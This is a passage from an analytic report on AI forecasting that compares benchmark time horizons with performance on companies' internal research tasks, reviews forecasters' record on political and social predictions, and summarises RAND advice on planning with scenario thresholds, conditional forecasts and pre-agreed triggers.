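None of these misses can be traced to a part that came unexpectedly from another industry. But forecasts of one or two years are a weak test of spillovers, because companies had already chosen their main route and bought much of their hardware. Heat-resistant polymerase took more than a decade to get from a microbiologist's culture collection into PCR. A forecast for 2050 leaves much more time for such a spillover.

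### Benchmarks and real work

Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may still be overestimating AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that AI does much worse on real work than extrapolated time horizons imply. He relies on figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own internal tasks, including those in OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026).

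Naam used each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate its METR time horizon. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimate was 33 times the horizon that OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times the one at Google. For the best AI available on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which Naam says is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure. Those ratios put the real horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

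The effect on a forecast date depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, horizons on real work would reach any given length 20 months after those on benchmarks, a modest delay. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. In that case, the delay would keep getting longer. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

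The gap also depends heavily on the success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The horizon at a 50 percent success rate is therefore probably around two or three hours, more than ten times as long as the horizon at 80 percent. Performance also varied too much by type of task for a single time horizon to describe it. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

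One of the three main objections from Naam's critics is that the Epoch index is a poor basis for estimating time horizons. That could change the size of the gap but would not remove it. In May, METR directly measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, which is about 15 times as long as 12 minutes, although Mythos is an Anthropic model and the 12-minute figure comes from OpenAI.

Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible, which matters a lot at high success rates. If nobody could complete 10 percent of the tasks, an AI would have to succeed at about 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent of the tasks at every length were impossible, no AI could have an 80 percent horizon, however capable it was.

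Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, finds this hard to believe, because OpenAI's latest model is not far behind Anthropic's. If AI had nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, OpenAI should be seeing a large effect too. OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they did in July and change several times as many lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost stopped growing. This fits the view that computing power for experiments limits research more than coding does, though researchers may also be running larger experiments.

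METR's latest work supports part of Naam's case. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) think the capabilities they describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that require judgment. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

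Revenue is the best evidence on the other side. Customers are paying much more than even very optimistic forecasters expected, which would be odd if AI were of little use outside benchmarks. The two findings are compatible if people get a lot of value from giving AI short tasks and correcting its mistakes. A 12-minute horizon is a serious problem for a forecast that AI will soon replace researchers, but a less serious one for a forecast that it will help them work faster.

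OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced in September that the company had met its year-old goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail most tasks of a few hours when working alone. The goal was also a dated forecast that came true on time, although OpenAI set it, worked toward it and measured the result. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

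### Politics and decisions

Most of these forecasts concern what AI can do. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters have a much worse record on politics, economics and culture, which increasingly determine what happens with AI. Its main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, start writing notes to themselves while solving problems, and then become agents. His estimate of the computing used in the largest training run of 2024 was also about right. But he expected a much larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and he expected the internet to split into separate ideological systems, which did not happen.

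*AI 2027* has a similar record. It expected China to bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but the companies still compete. The AI Digest respondents also expected public concern about technology to rise to more than three times the level it actually reached. Forecasts of technical progress have not always been better than forecasts of social effects, since forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and were right that employment would not change much at first. Still, extending a trend cannot show how a government will react to an accident.

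Political decisions can also change when the technology arrives. The dates that the AI Futures Project published in August assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, and its November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 on that assumption, and a 30 percent chance that companies or governments will slow down enough to prevent it. The overall chance of the milestone is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent. A reader who overlooks the assumption would overestimate the chance by 18 percentage points.

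AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report of an actual slowdown, in which Anthropic delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement.

### Planning without a reliable date

LEAP asked its panelists which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute left the answers out of its published highlights. Those answers may be more useful than the date itself. If planners knew that experts disagreed because of, say, the supply of electricity, they could watch the construction of power stations. They can't tell what to watch if they know only that the middle half of the possible dates spans 26 years.

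*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, offers advice on how to act without a reliable date for AGI. Language models did most of the drafting, and researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Its survey dates match those of Grace and colleagues, but it describes the 2116 estimate for automating every occupation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues had told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Slow adoption therefore cannot explain the 69-year gap between the estimates for tasks and occupations, unless respondents ignored the instruction.

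RAND's recommendations do not depend on that mistake. The first is to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as military planners prepare for conflicts they consider unlikely. In a simple case, preparation is worthwhile if the chance of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. If preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, the threshold is 5 percent. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters would give a much higher one. Both exceed the threshold, so the two groups would make the same decision about a plan that only needs to be ready by 2039, even though they disagree widely about the date.

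A range is more useful than a median because a government that plans only for 2050 will be unprepared if AGI arrives in 2032, and one that spends its whole budget preparing for 2028 may have nothing left if AGI comes later. Carlini's results suggest that the range should usually be wider than the one a forecaster first gives.

RAND also recommends conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an event under each of several policies. If the chance of a disaster is 20 percent under current rules and 8 percent with mandatory testing, a minister can compare the difference with the cost of the tests. With only the 20 percent figure, the minister could not judge whether testing was worthwhile. Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because only one of the policies will be tried.

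The third recommendation is to agree in advance on observable triggers for reconsidering a plan. RAND's examples include AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The dispute over Naam's figures shows that such triggers need careful wording, because an AI could meet the first one on a benchmark long before it did so in a company's daily work. A usable trigger has to specify the tasks, the success rate and who does the measuring, preferably someone other than the company that makes the AI.

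It also has to leave enough time to respond. If a response takes L months to prepare and the measured quantity doubles every D months, the trigger should be set at

X / 2^(L/D),

where X is the level at which the response must be ready. Suppose that a regulator wants new rules in place when AI can reliably do a month of work, or about 160 hours, and that writing them takes a year. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the regulator should start when it reaches 20 hours. If it doubles every three months, the regulator should start at 10. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this rate since 2025, so the lower trigger is the safer choice when starting early costs little.
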